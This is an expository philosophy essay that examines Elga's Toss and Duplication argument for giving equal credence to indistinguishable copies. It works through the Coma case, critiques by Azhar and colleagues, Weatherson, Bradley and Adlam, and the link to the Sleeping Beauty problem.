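# Elga's Toss and Duplication Case and the Principle of Indifference Between Copies

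## The Toss and Duplication case and what it is meant to prove

Toss and Duplication is a thought experiment about rational belief from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a biased coin and make a copy of him. In the morning, neither Al nor the copy can tell which of the two he is. Elga argues that Al should be 50% confident that he is the original. The case is meant to support a general rule: if someone knows that his world contains several people whose experience he could not tell apart from his own, he should think it equally likely that he is any one of them.

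Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, list uses of Elga's rule beyond the original puzzle, in debates over whether we live in a computer simulation and over probability in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. They also quote Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens, who work on that interpretation and who praised Elga for deriving the rule from innocuous-looking principles rather than simply postulating it. It is worth checking line by line whether his derivation works.

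### Dr. Evil and O'Leary

Elga begins with Dr. Evil, who is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

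Dr. Evil does not care what happens to duplicates. He can therefore ignore the threat and carry on if he may stay certain that he is Dr. Evil, but he risks torture by carrying on if he ought to take seriously the possibility that he is Dup. What he should do depends on his credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that he is Dr. Evil.

Dr. Evil's uncertainty is unusual because he may know everything about what his world contains, including one Dr. Evil on the moon and one Dup in a laboratory, and still not know which of them he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives a famous older example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which god he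 is.

Philosophers describe such ignorance using centered worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be. A centered world is a possible world with a designated individual and time, and it represents being that individual at that time in that world. Someone who is unsure what the world is like spreads his credence over several possible worlds, while someone who is unsure who he is or what time it is spreads it over several centered worlds, which may all belong to the same possible world.

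The simplest example is O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that the two awakenings will feel exactly alike because by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first. When he wakes at 1:00, he could, for all he knows, be in either of two centered worlds. Both have the same possible world and the same man at their center, and they differ only in the time.

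O'Leary's failure to remember an earlier awakening gives him no reason to think that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Elga compares him to someone who is sure that, if anyone had tickled him in the last five minutes, he would have forgotten it by now. That person's failure to remember any tickling is no evidence that there was none. When O'Leary was shut in at 9:00, he was confident that his state of mind occurred only once in all of history. At 1:00 he is confident that his present state occurs twice and that his memory misleads him in one of the two occurrences, so he should be unsure of the time.

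The message has the same effect on Dr. Evil. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but Dup has the same memories and didn't grow up that way. According to Elga, Dr. Evil may still trust his memories as an accurate record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but he may no longer conclude from them that he is Dr. Evil.

### The restricted indifference principle

All this shows at most that O'Leary and Dr. Evil should be unsure. It does not yet say how unsure, and a villain who was 99% confident of being the original might well decide to take his chances. To get a number, Elga calls two centered worlds similar when they meet two conditions:

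1. They share one possible world, so that they differ at most in the designated person or the designated time.
2. The designated people, at the designated times, are in subjectively indistinguishable states: the same apparent memories, and experiences that feel just the same.

Elga's INDIFFERENCE principle, here called the restricted indifference principle, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Under this principle, O'Leary should divide his credence equally between 1:00 and 2:00, and Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but admits some discomfort with this conclusion, since the same reasoning could lead to a "brain race" in which each side tries to make more copies than the other.

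The first condition requires the two centered worlds to belong to the same possible world. Without it, the principle would say that any two centered worlds that feel the same from the inside deserve equal credence, a stronger claim that Elga labels ABSURD-CLAIM-THAT-I-DON'T-ENDORSE. That claim implies that you should think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world, with experiences just like your current ones, as that you are in your actual situation. The restricted principle doesn't imply this, because the two situations belong to different possible worlds, and one possible world can be far less plausible than another. On Elga's view, you may still give very little credence to the idea that the world is nothing like what you take it to be, but you may not have a similar bias against being one of several indistinguishable people whom you already believe to exist.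 *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), which sets out an argument that Elga builds on the principle, also stresses that the principle does not allow one to give situations equal credence just because they are subjectively indistinguishable.

The restriction also helps the principle avoid some old problems. A crude rule of indifference, which gives equal credence to every possibility that one's evidence leaves open, contradicts itself. Builes illustrates this with a die in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. The die either lands on 1 or does not, so the credence in a 1 should be 1/2, but it has six faces, so the credence should be 1/6. Elga's principle avoids this contradiction by specifying that the possibilities to count are centered worlds, each described in full detail. The usual grounds for preferring one hypothesis to another, such as simplicity and explanatory power,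 also cannot favor one of two similar centered worlds, because the two agree on every fact about what the world contains.

Builes thinks that any uneven split would be arbitrary, because nothing would justify being, say, 28.1% confident of being in the first of two identical rooms. He adds that an uneven split would make a person disagree with his own duplicate. If Dr. Evil leans towards thinking he is safe on the moon, then so does Dup, and they disagree about which of them is in danger even though neither can tell his situation from the other's.

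These are decent reasons for treating an even split as the natural default, and Azhar and colleagues are willing to accept the principle on that basis even though they reject Elga's proof. Elga wants to prove the stronger claim that a person who divides his credence unevenly between similar centered worlds has made a mistake, and that anyone who accepts certain modest claims about a coin is committed to saying so.

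### Duplication, with a coin added

The argument starts from a stripped-down version of Dr. Evil's predicament, without the torture.

In Elga's Duplication case, researchers copy Al while he sleeps and put the copy in a replica of his surroundings. When the two men wake in the morning, their states are subjectively indistinguishable. Al knew in advance exactly what the researchers would do. We can suppose for simplicity that, on waking, he is unsure only whether he is Al or the duplicate.

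Toss and Duplication adds one event. After Al goes to sleep, the researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Then they duplicate him, whatever the result. The next morning Al and the duplicate wake, again in subjectively indistinguishable states, and neither has learned how the coin landed. There are two people in the morning if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. (In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the subject of Elga's earlier *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), the coin does make a difference of this kind, since it fixes how many times the sleeper wakes.)

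Elga can safely add a coin toss to Duplication because the toss doesn't affect whether or how the researchers copy Al. Al's credence that he is the original should therefore be the same with the coin as without it, so anything proved about that credence in Toss and Duplication also holds in Duplication.

The coin adds a known chance, which plain Duplication lacks. In Duplication, Al has no objective probability to rely on. He cannot reason that he had a 50% chance of turning out to be the duplicate, as if someone had drawn lots over where to put him. *Against Self-Location* (2024) stresses this point in criticising principles like Elga's. It argues that with a die or a dropped needle we can study the process that produces the outcome and set our credences by it, but that no process puts an observer in one centered world rather than another. Elga uses the coin to get around this difficulty.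 He starts from the one number in the story that everybody accepts, the 10%, and tries to work out from it what Al should think about who he is.

A rule we can call chance deference links the number to Al's beliefs: credence in an outcome should equal its known objective chance, unless one has evidence bearing on the outcome itself. Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* gives the standard statement of the rule and names it the Principal Principle. If you are sure that a coin is fair, your credence in heads should be 50%. It should stay at 50% even if you know that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided you somehow remain sure that it is fair, because past tosses bear on the next one only as evidence about the chance. But if a fairly reliable witness saw the coin land and tells you the result, that testimony bears directly on the outcome, and your credence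 may then differ from the chance.

Lewis noted in passing that people can be unsure of their place within a world as well as unsure which world they are in. He said that a fully general treatment would use centered worlds, but that he would ignore this complication. Al has the kind of uncertainty that Lewis set aside.

### The three premises

When Al wakes in Toss and Duplication, four centered worlds are open to him:

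- HeadsAl: the coin landed heads, and he is Al.
- HeadsDup: the coin landed heads, and he is the duplicate.
- TailsAl: the coin landed tails, and he is Al.
- TailsDup: the coin landed tails, and he is the duplicate.

All four cases feel the same. HeadsAl and HeadsDup are similar in Elga's sense, and so are TailsAl and TailsDup, but no heads case is similar to a tails case, because the coin lands differently in them and so they belong to different possible worlds. The stronger claim is wrong because it would give each of the four cases a credence of 25%, which would make Al 50% confident that the coin landed heads when he knows it had a 10% chance of doing so.

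The premises also need the notion of conditional credence, which is credence in one thing on the supposition of another. Lewis defines it as a quotient:

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

Of all the credence that a person gives to Y, it is the share that falls where X is true as well. Now let P stand for the credences that Al ought to have when he first wakes. Elga claims:

1. P(heads) = 10%
2. P(heads | HeadsAl or TailsAl) = 10%
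3. P(heads | HeadsAl or TailsDup) = 10%

The first premise is chance deference. Al knew before he slept that heads had a 10% chance, and on waking he has neither gained nor lost any information that bears on the toss.

The second concerns what Al should think about the coin on the supposition that he is Al, which is what "HeadsAl or TailsAl" means. The researchers make the copy in the same way however the coin lands, so learning that he is the original should give him no evidence about the toss, and his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

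The third premise uses an odder supposition, that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says the credence in heads should be 10% on this supposition too. But the supposition ties the coin to Al's identity, so anyone who thinks that Al has even a slight reason to believe himself the original will say that it favours heads. Elga himself calls the premise controversial, and he defends it with a further case, Coma, in which the coin toss determines which of the two men wakes up.

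The first two premises let Al be as confident as he likes that he is the original, and only the third rules this out. Suppose that he wakes 90% confident that he is the original and treats the coin as irrelevant to who he is. His credences are then 9% in HeadsAl, 81% in TailsAl, 1% in HeadsDup and 9% in TailsDup. He satisfies the first premise, since his credence in heads is 9% plus 1%, or 10%. He satisfies the second, since 9% is a tenth of the 90% that he gives to being Al. But he violates the third, because he gives HeadsAl and TailsDup 9% each, so his credence in heads on the supposition that one of them is true is 50% rather than 10%.

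Most of the debate has therefore passed over the first two. Azhar and colleagues accept both. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson calls the first uncontroversial but finds the second and third dubious, since he doubts that Al's evidence supports any precise credence about who Al is. He still aims his criticism at the third, because he thinks an argument good enough to establish it would also establish the second.

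### The proof

Elga puts the derivation in a footnote. It needs nothing beyond the definition of conditional credence and some arithmetic.

Start with the second and third premises. Both set a conditional credence in heads at 10%, so the two conditional credences are equal. In each of them, the only way for heads to be true is HeadsAl. Written out as quotients, they give:

P(HeadsAl) / [P(HeadsAl) + P(TailsAl)] = P(HeadsAl) / [P(HeadsAl) + P(TailsDup)]

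The numerators are the same, and they are not zero, or the quotients could not come to 10%. So the denominators must be equal too. Take P(HeadsAl) away from both, and what remains is:

P(TailsAl) = P(TailsDup)

Al's credence in HeadsAl is a tenth of his total credence in HeadsAl and TailsAl, and also a tenth of his total credence in HeadsAl and TailsDup, so his credences in TailsAl and TailsDup must be equal. By the first premise, his credence in tails is 90%, so each of the two tails cases gets 45%.

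That settles the matter if the coin landed tails. For heads, Elga turns to the first and second premises. Together they say that Al's credence in heads is the same whether or not he supposes that he is Al. The same then holds for tails, and so the ratio of heads to tails must also be the same with the supposition as without it:

P(HeadsAl) / P(TailsAl) = P(heads) / P(tails) = 10% / 90% = 1/9

Since P(TailsAl) is 45%, P(HeadsAl) is a ninth of that, or 5%. Al's credence in heads is 10% in all, and HeadsAl and HeadsDup have to add up to it, which leaves 5% for HeadsDup. So:

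P(HeadsAl) = P(HeadsDup)

The complete set of credences looks like this:

| | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Al should be 50% confident that he is Al. The coin toss had no effect on the copying, so he should be equally confident of this in Duplication, the case without the toss. This conclusion is the restricted indifference principle applied to that case.

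The result does not depend on the 10% figure. Azhar and colleagues rework the footnote for a coin with any chance of heads other than 0 or 1, and Elga's three premises still imply an even split between Al and the duplicate. Neither they nor Weatherson disputes the algebra, so if the conclusion is wrong, at least one of the premises must be wrong.

### From Al to everyone

Al's situation is artificially tidy, because he is unsure of only one thing besides the coin. A real person in his bed would be unsure of a thousand others, and would spread his credence over a vast number of centered worlds. Elga deals with this in an appendix. Pick any two similar centered worlds from the crowd, A, centered on Al, and D, centered on the duplicate, and look only at Al's credences conditional on "A or D". On that supposition he does divide all his credence between two similar centered worlds, just as in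 Duplication. Now add a coin toss, which splits A and D into four, state the three premises again as claims about these conditional credences, and run the same proof. The result is:

P(A | A or D) = P(D | A or D)

Both sides of the equation are fractions with the denominator P(A or D), so their numerators, P(A) and P(D), are equal. Elga says the same reasoning applies to times, so O'Leary should be as confident that it is 2:00 as that it is 1:00.

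Weatherson grants that Duplication is a perfectly general case, but he finds a gap in the wording of the principle. Leslie, like O'Leary, is in the trunk of her car and will wake twice. She has also discovered an element, Bernoullium, and knows only that its half-life is between one and two nanoseconds. A centered world specifies everything, including the half-life, which could have uncountably many values, none of which seems more likely to her than the rest. So she gives each centered world a credence of zero. Because these credences are all equal, Leslie obeys the principle even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second awakening.

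The repair is to state the principle for conditional credences from the start, so that one's credence in each of two similar centered worlds should be 1/2, given that one is in one of them. Builes adopts a principle of this form but replaces indistinguishable experience with compatibility with one's evidence. Weatherson thinks Leslie's case requires strengthening the principle further, so that it applies directly to a broad property such as "this is my first awakening", whatever the half-life of Bernoullium. Elga endorses neither version in his paper, but Weatherson suspects he should accept both. It would be strange if Leslie could rationally be 90% confident that this was her first awakening, but had to drop to 50% once she made up her mind about the half-life.

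## The Coma case and the disputed third premise

To defend the third premise, Elga describes an experiment in which Al would actually learn its odd supposition, "HeadsAl or TailsDup".

In Coma, the researchers toss the same coin and copy Al as before, but let only one of the two men wake in the morning. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma. If it lands tails, the duplicate wakes and Al goes into a coma. Al knows the plan in advance. Weatherson adds that the man in the coma must never wake, and has the researchers strangle him to ensure this.

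Elga's defence has two steps. The first connects Coma with Toss and Duplication. A man who wakes in Coma knows that "HeadsAl or TailsDup" is true, so he has the same evidence about the coin as a man who wakes in Toss and Duplication and is then told this. His credence in heads in Coma should therefore equal the conditional credence in the third premise. For doubters, Elga describes Delayed Coma, in which both men wake and one of them goes into a coma five minutes later. The man still awake after five minutes has learned "HeadsAl or TailsDup", and Elga thinks that shrinking the delay to zero should not change what he ought to believe about the coin.

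The second step uses the same reasoning as the first premise. According to Elga, when Al wakes in Coma, he has also neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss, so his credence in heads should still be 10%.

In Coma, the man who wakes is Al if and only if the coin landed heads, so he should also be 10% confident that he is Al. This doesn't conflict with the 50% that Elga argues for in Toss and Duplication, because both men are certain to wake in that case, while in Coma the duplicate is nine times as likely as Al to wake.

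### Al's memories

An obvious objection is that Al remembers being Al as a child and should trust his memories. He should then be confident that he is Al, and therefore that the coin landed heads.

Elga replies by describing the night before, when Al has trouble getting to sleep because he knows he will go into a coma if the coin lands tails. If the objection were right, Al could predict that, however the coin landed, whoever woke in the morning ought to announce with relief, "I made it!" Elga thinks this is plainly wrong. Al was sure all along that somebody would wake with exactly these memories, so having them gives him no evidence about the toss.

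Elga credits the philosopher Jim Pryor with an intermediate view, on which Al's knowledge of the experiment only partly undermines his memories, so his credence in heads should be slightly higher than 10%. Elga rejects this view in a footnote without arguing against it separately. Elga's point about the night before still counts against it, though less forcefully, because Al could predict that whoever woke would be slightly more confident of heads than the chance warrants.

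### The charge of circularity

Azhar and colleagues accept the first step but argue that the second is circular. They say that by the time Al wakes in Coma, he has lost relevant information, because he is no longer sure that he is Al, and gained some, because he has learned that he is the original if and only if the coin landed heads. If he had any tendency to think he was the original, he should now lean towards heads.

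They work out by how much. Let a be Al's credence, on waking in Toss and Duplication, that he is Al. The second premise makes the coin independent of who he is, so his credence in HeadsAl is 0.1a and his credence in TailsDup is 0.9(1 − a). In Coma only these two possibilities remain, and his credence in heads is the first one's share of the total:

P(heads in Coma) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

If a is 0.5, this comes to 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. If a is 0.9, it comes to 50%, as in the earlier example. Some other values are:

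| Credence that he is Al, in Toss and Duplication | Credence in heads, in Coma |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 12% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

For the credence in heads to stay at 0.1, the denominator must equal a. That gives 0.1a + 0.9(1 − a) = a, so 1.8a = 0.9, and a = 0.5. Al's credence in heads therefore stays at the known chance only if he already thinks it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate. Azhar and colleagues also run Elga's proof with their formula in place of the third premise, and they get back whatever value of a they put in. They conclude that Al can start with any credence without contradicting himself.

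Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email, and they print a summary of the exchange with his permission. He pointed out that the third premise could be left undefended if people find it credible for reasons other than a prior commitment to the restricted indifference principle. Azhar and colleagues agree that such an argument would not be circular, but they say they have no independent reason to find the premise credible. They maintain that Elga's published argument, in which he does try to support the premise, is circular.

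The arithmetic doesn't settle whether they are right. Given Elga's first two premises, the third is equivalent to an even split, but the premises of any valid argument guarantee its conclusion. The dispute depends on whether someone undecided about the even split has a reason to accept 10% in Coma. Chance deference seems to provide one, since Al knows the chance and has neither seen the coin nor heard from anyone who has. But chance deference makes an exception for evidence that bears on the outcome, and waking up is such evidence if Al has grounds for thinking he is the original. Elga derives a from the credence in Coma, while his critics reason in the opposite direction.

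If the researchers ran Coma a hundred times, about ten originals and ninety duplicates would wake. These proportions would support a credence of 10% only if Al thought himself equally likely to be any of the hundred who wake. That assumption is very close to the principle in dispute, so imagining the repeated runs doesn't help justify the credence.

So Elga hasn't proved the principle to someone who rejects it, but he has shown that rejecting it can have implausible consequences. Anyone who lets Al be 90% confident that he is the original must also let him be 50% confident, when he wakes in the Coma case, that the coin landed heads. It is hard to believe that this credence is reasonable, because Al knows the coin had a 10% chance of heads and has learned only that he woke up, when he already knew that somebody just like him would wake however the coin landed. It is much easier to believe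 that a man who is 55% confident of being the original should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 12%, so the argument gives little reason to reject a view like Pryor's.

### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson thinks Al may have no definite credence in heads when he wakes. He agrees that Al has no particular reason to raise or lower his credence, but he denies that this gives Al a reason to keep it the same.

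Weatherson relies on a distinction from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Weatherson calls propositions about where the ball will land risky. He calls a proposition uncertain when nobody has comparable grounds for giving it a precise probability, as with the proposition that there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Moving from uncertainty to risk takes evidence, and he objects that indifference principles produce precise probabilities from ignorance alone.

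He represents uncertainty with imprecise credences, which model a person's state of belief as a set of probability functions. An uncertain proposition gets a range of values, and a risky one gets a single number. When the person learns something, they update every function in the set in the ordinary way. This lets Al treat the two hypotheses about himself alike without giving each exactly 50%. He could, for example, have a credence of 20% to 80% in being Al and the same range in being the duplicate.

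Weatherson uses a six-horse race to show how uncertainty spreads. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses, so for her it is risky that the die landed on 2 and uncertain that horse 2 will win. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won, so she now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won.

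One function in Jane's set gives horse 2 a 30% probability of winning. It gives a probability of 5% to the die landing on 2 and horse 2 winning, and one in six to Mack winning his bet. Once Jane knows that he has won, the function's probability for a 2 is 5% divided by one sixth, which is 30%. Every other function likewise ends up giving a 2 the same probability it gave horse 2, so her credence in a 2 goes from exactly one in six to the whole range she had for the horse.

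Weatherson thinks the same thing happens to Al in Coma, where he wakes knowing that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If his credence in being the original ranged from 20% to 80% in Toss and Duplication, and every function in the set treated the coin as independent of who he is, then his credence in heads in Coma would range from about 3% to about 31%. That range includes 10%, but nothing requires him to settle on that value.

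He has two further doubts about whether Al's evidence has no bearing on how the coin landed. First, Al will have stray thoughts on waking, perhaps about his girlfriend or his kidneys, and he can't be sure that these are independent of who he is. Second, some philosophers hold that a person's evidence depends on his surroundings as well as on how things seem to him. Al may not know whether they are right, and if they are, he and the duplicate might have different evidence.

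### Bradley's defence of the 10%

Bradley's doctoral thesis, *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007), defends Elga against these objections. The stray thoughts are the easiest to deal with. We can suppose that the two men are identical molecule for molecule and in identical surroundings, so if Al would wake thinking about his kidneys, the duplicate would too. As for evidence that depends on one's surroundings, Bradley replies that people can only be guided by their internal states, though he admits this won't convince his opponents.

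Bradley thinks Weatherson has the direction of influence backwards in the horse race. He argues that uncertainty comes from a lack of information, so a known chance should override it, and Jane should end up giving each horse a probability of one in six. He supports this with a simpler race between two horses, in which Mack chooses his bet with a coin that has a 99% chance of picking Horse 1, and Jane hears that he has won. Bradley says she should now be very confident that Horse 1 won, and that it would be absurd for her to stay as uncertain as before.

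But imprecise credences needn't have that absurd result. If Jane's credence in Horse 1 ranged from 10% to 90% beforehand, it will range from about 92% to 99.9% after the news. She would be as uncertain as before only if it had ranged from 0 to 1. Weatherson suggested something similar in correspondence with Bradley, that her credence would stay imprecise but move into a higher range. Bradley objects that she could then never eliminate uncertainty. On his view, someone who had no idea how many cards are in a deck, and then learned that there are 52, would still have no precise credence in drawing the ace of spades. But this doesn't follow if every credence function in the set obeys chance deference, because each will then give the ace a probability of 1/52 once the number of cards is known.

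Weatherson also suggested that uncertainty might spread only when a person has information she doesn't know how to evaluate, such as that one horse has better form and another likes soft ground. Bradley answers that Al isn't in this position, because he lacks information about who he is.

Bradley's later article, *Confirmation in a Branching World* (2010), puts the reply about chance more directly. Bradley argues that Al has a reason to keep his credence, because it matches the known chance, and that he should keep it unless something defeats that reason. (The article misdescribes Elga's experiment as having a fair coin and a copy made only on tails.) Bradley also mentions a technical literature on "dilation", in which new evidence spreads a precise credence into a range, and thinks it might help Weatherson.

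However, a known chance doesn't always determine how confident someone should be. If Jane had good reason to think horse 2 had an 80% chance of winning, then on hearing of Mack's success she should be 80% confident that the die landed on 2, even though she knows it was fair, because his win is evidence about the die. Al's credence in heads should still match the coin's known chance only if his uncertainty about who he is, unlike Jane's uncertainty about the horses, cannot bear on how the coin landed.

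Bradley has a general principle to this effect, a version of what he calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. If someone gains or loses only self-locating beliefs (about who or where she is, or what time it is), and she was not uncertain about them beforehand, she should not change her credence in anything else. For example, a rollercoaster passenger who knows she will soon reach the top of the loop learns "I am at the top now" when she gets there, but this gives her no reason to change her mind about what the world is like. Al knew before he slept that he would lose the belief that he was Al, so losing it should not affect his credence in heads. Bradley thinks Elga implicitly relies on this thesis.

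It would give the third premise the independent support that Azhar and colleagues find missing, since it doesn't mention equal credence between copies. But it is controversial. Bradley admits that in accepting it he disagrees with almost everyone who has written on the subject, and that most of them would reject it because of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the later article Bradley adds that it is odd for Elga to rely on a premise of this kind, because Elga's earlier paper on Sleeping Beauty seems to reject it.

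### Whether Coma tells us about Toss and Duplication

Bradley's thesis applies to Coma but not to Delayed Coma, where Al spends five minutes unsure whether "HeadsAl or TailsDup" is true and then learns that it is. Bradley holds that people who learn something self-locating after being uncertain about it should update in the ordinary way, so Al should use the formula with whatever value of a he started from. If he began 90% confident that he was Al, he would end up 50% confident of heads in Delayed Coma, but the thesis would keep him at 10% in Coma. Under Elga's first step, the two answers must match, so a must be 50%. Someone who wants to keep an uneven split can therefore accept 10% in Coma and reject the first step.

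*Against Self-Location*, by the philosopher Emily Adlam, takes this route. In Coma, only one man wakes in each possible world, so when he asks whether he is Al, he is asking which possible world is actual. The toss decides this, and its chances give him a reason to put the probability that he is Al at 10%. In Duplication, both men wake in the same possible world, and nothing decides which of them he is. Toss and Duplication combines the two kinds of uncertainty.

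Adlam thinks that someone may rationally divide his credence between people in the same possible world however he likes, as long as he obeys the laws of probability. If so, the conditional credence in the third premise has no single correct value, because it depends on a, which Al may choose freely. His credence in heads in Coma does have a correct value, so we can't require the two to be equal. Philosophers usually take a conditional credence to be the credence a person should have on learning that the condition is true. Adlam replies that this is an interpretation of the formula, not part of its definition, and that the interpretation is wrong in this case.

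Elga could fairly complain that this objection assumes Al may divide his credence as he likes, which is what Elga is trying to disprove. The objection also has an awkward consequence in Delayed Coma. Suppose that Al gives HeadsAl and TailsDup 9% each, and then learns only that one of the two is true. Ordinary updating takes him to 50% in each, but to agree with Coma he must go to 10% in heads and 90% in tails. Adlam can accept this, since she doubts that there is any compelling rule for updating such credences, but it would be harder to accept for someone who favours the original because he trusts Al's memories.

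Adlam's article is due to appear in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in a volume dated 2027. *Questioning Self-Location*, her 2026 summary of it, leaves out Coma but keeps the general view. Adlam imagines researchers making seven duplicates of you, each with a different hair colour, and destroying your original body. If you wanted the seven to win as much as possible between them, you would bet on your hair colour as if each colour were equally likely. But if you knew the red-haired one was about to die, you might prefer to bet in a way that benefited only the others. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, such credences merely reflect how much you care about each duplicate.

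In the original article, Adlam concedes that Elga's argument may succeed as a description of how people would naturally assign their credences. Nobody has any experience of being copied, so in Toss and Duplication Al may naturally reason as he would in the closest familiar case, which is probably something like Coma. But Adlam thinks that a principle with only this support is too weak for the scientific uses people make of it, such as arguments that we are probably living in a simulation.

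## Sleeping Beauty and cases where the coin decides the number of copies

In Toss and Duplication, two people wake up however the coin lands, whereas in the Sleeping Beauty problem the coin determines the number of awakenings. Elga doesn't mention Sleeping Beauty when he argues for the restricted indifference principle, but his earlier answer to it makes his argument about Al harder to defend.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first awakening. All the awakenings feel the same, and Beauty knows the plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

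Elga begins with two tempting answers. The first is 1/2, because Beauty knows the coin is fair and learns nothing new when she wakes, since she always knew she would. The second is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads. People who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and people who answer 1/3 are called thirders.

Elga is a thirder, but he argues for 1/3 without relying on repeated runs. Beauty has three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Suppose first that she learns the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday then belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike to her, so by the restricted indifference principle she should give them equal credence.

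Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it afterwards, and Elga thinks this should make no difference to her credence. If they do, the fair coin has not been tossed yet when she learns the day, so by chance deference her credence in heads should be 1/2. Before she learns the day, then, "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" should get equal credence. Each of the three possibilities should therefore get credence 1/3.

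Indifference between the two days determines the exact value of Beauty's credence in heads, but it isn't the reason that her credence falls. Let m be her credence that it is Monday, given that the coin landed tails. The second step alone implies that her credence in heads is m / (1 + m), which is 1/3 if m is 1/2 and about 47% if m is 90%. As Bradley notes, it is 1/2 only if she gives no credence to its being Tuesday.

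### Lewis's reply

In his 2001 reply to Elga, David Lewis accepted the first step and rejected the second. On his view, Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she wakes, and she divides the 1/2 for tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails on Tuesday. Heads is now twice as likely as tails, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3.

Lewis relied on the exception to chance deference for evidence that bears on the outcome. He claimed that Beauty gets such evidence when she learns that it is Monday, because she learns something about her position relative to the future. Bradley thinks Lewis put this too briefly and spells out an argument for it. If Beauty learned that it was Tuesday, her credence in heads would drop to zero. Her credence before she learns the day must be a weighted average of the credences she would have after learning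 that it is Monday and after learning that it is Tuesday. Since the Tuesday credence is zero, learning that it is Monday must raise her credence in heads.

The thirder can agree with all this, since on that view the news raises Beauty's credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2. The averaging argument shows that an ordinary updater can't be at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but it doesn't show which credence is wrong. In a podcast interview with Carroll, Elga said that he is still tentatively a thirder, and that he finds it hard to deny that Beauty should be 50% confident of heads if she knows it is Monday and the researchers are about to toss the coin. This claim about Monday does seem more secure than the claim that her credence can't change when she wakes. But a halfer who accepts the claim about waking can still hold, as Lewis did, that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence.

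### If the researchers copy Al only on tails

To get a similar disagreement about Al, we have to change Elga's experiment. Suppose the coin again has a 10% chance of heads, but the researchers copy Al only if it lands tails. When he wakes, the possibilities are HeadsAl, TailsAl and TailsDup.

A thirder gives TailsAl and TailsDup equal credence, and thinks that if Al learned he was Al, his credence in heads should be 10%. TailsAl must then be nine times as likely as HeadsAl, so the credences in HeadsAl, TailsAl and TailsDup are in the ratio 1:9:9, and the credence in heads is 1/19, or about 5.3%. A Lewisian halfer keeps 10% for heads and divides the remaining 90% equally between TailsAl and TailsDup. If Al then learns that he is Al, his credence in heads rises to 10/55, or about 18%.

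| | Thirder | Lewis's halfer |
|---|---|---|
| HeadsAl | 5.3% | 10% |
| TailsAl | 47.4% | 45% |
| TailsDup | 47.4% | 45% |
| Heads, after learning "I am Al" | 10% | 18.2% |

Both of them obey the restricted indifference principle. They disagree about the counterpart of Elga's second premise, that Al's credence in heads should be 10% supposing he is Al. Elga's reason for that premise doesn't apply here, because the copying now depends on the toss. A thirder would have to adapt the argument about Monday instead. The researchers could wake Al first, then toss the coin, and make and wake the duplicate the next day only if it landed tails.

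Thirders and Lewis's halfers agree about the original Toss and Duplication case. The thirder gives HeadsAl, HeadsDup, TailsAl and TailsDup credences in the ratio 1:1:9:9, so heads gets 2/20, or 10%. Lewis's halfer also gives heads 10%, and both say it should stay at 10% if Al learns who he is. Someone can therefore accept Elga's conclusion about Al without taking a side on Sleeping Beauty.

### Why Beauty's credence changes and Al's does not

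Elga's reasons in the two papers are harder to reconcile. In 2000, he held that Beauty's credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 on Monday although she has received no new information. By new information he meant evidence that rules out a possible world. Her memory hasn't failed either, since the researchers don't give her the drug until after the first awakening. In 2004, he held that Al should stay at 10% in Coma because his information about the toss hasn't changed. Bradley's Relevance-Limiting Thesis would justify Elga's claim about Al, but it rules out his claim about Beauty.

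The two verdicts are still consistent. A thirder can weight each result of the toss by its chance multiplied by the number of awakenings it leads to. For Beauty, this gives 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 2 for tails, so her credence in heads is 1/3. In Coma, one man wakes however the coin lands, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 and the credence in heads is 10%.

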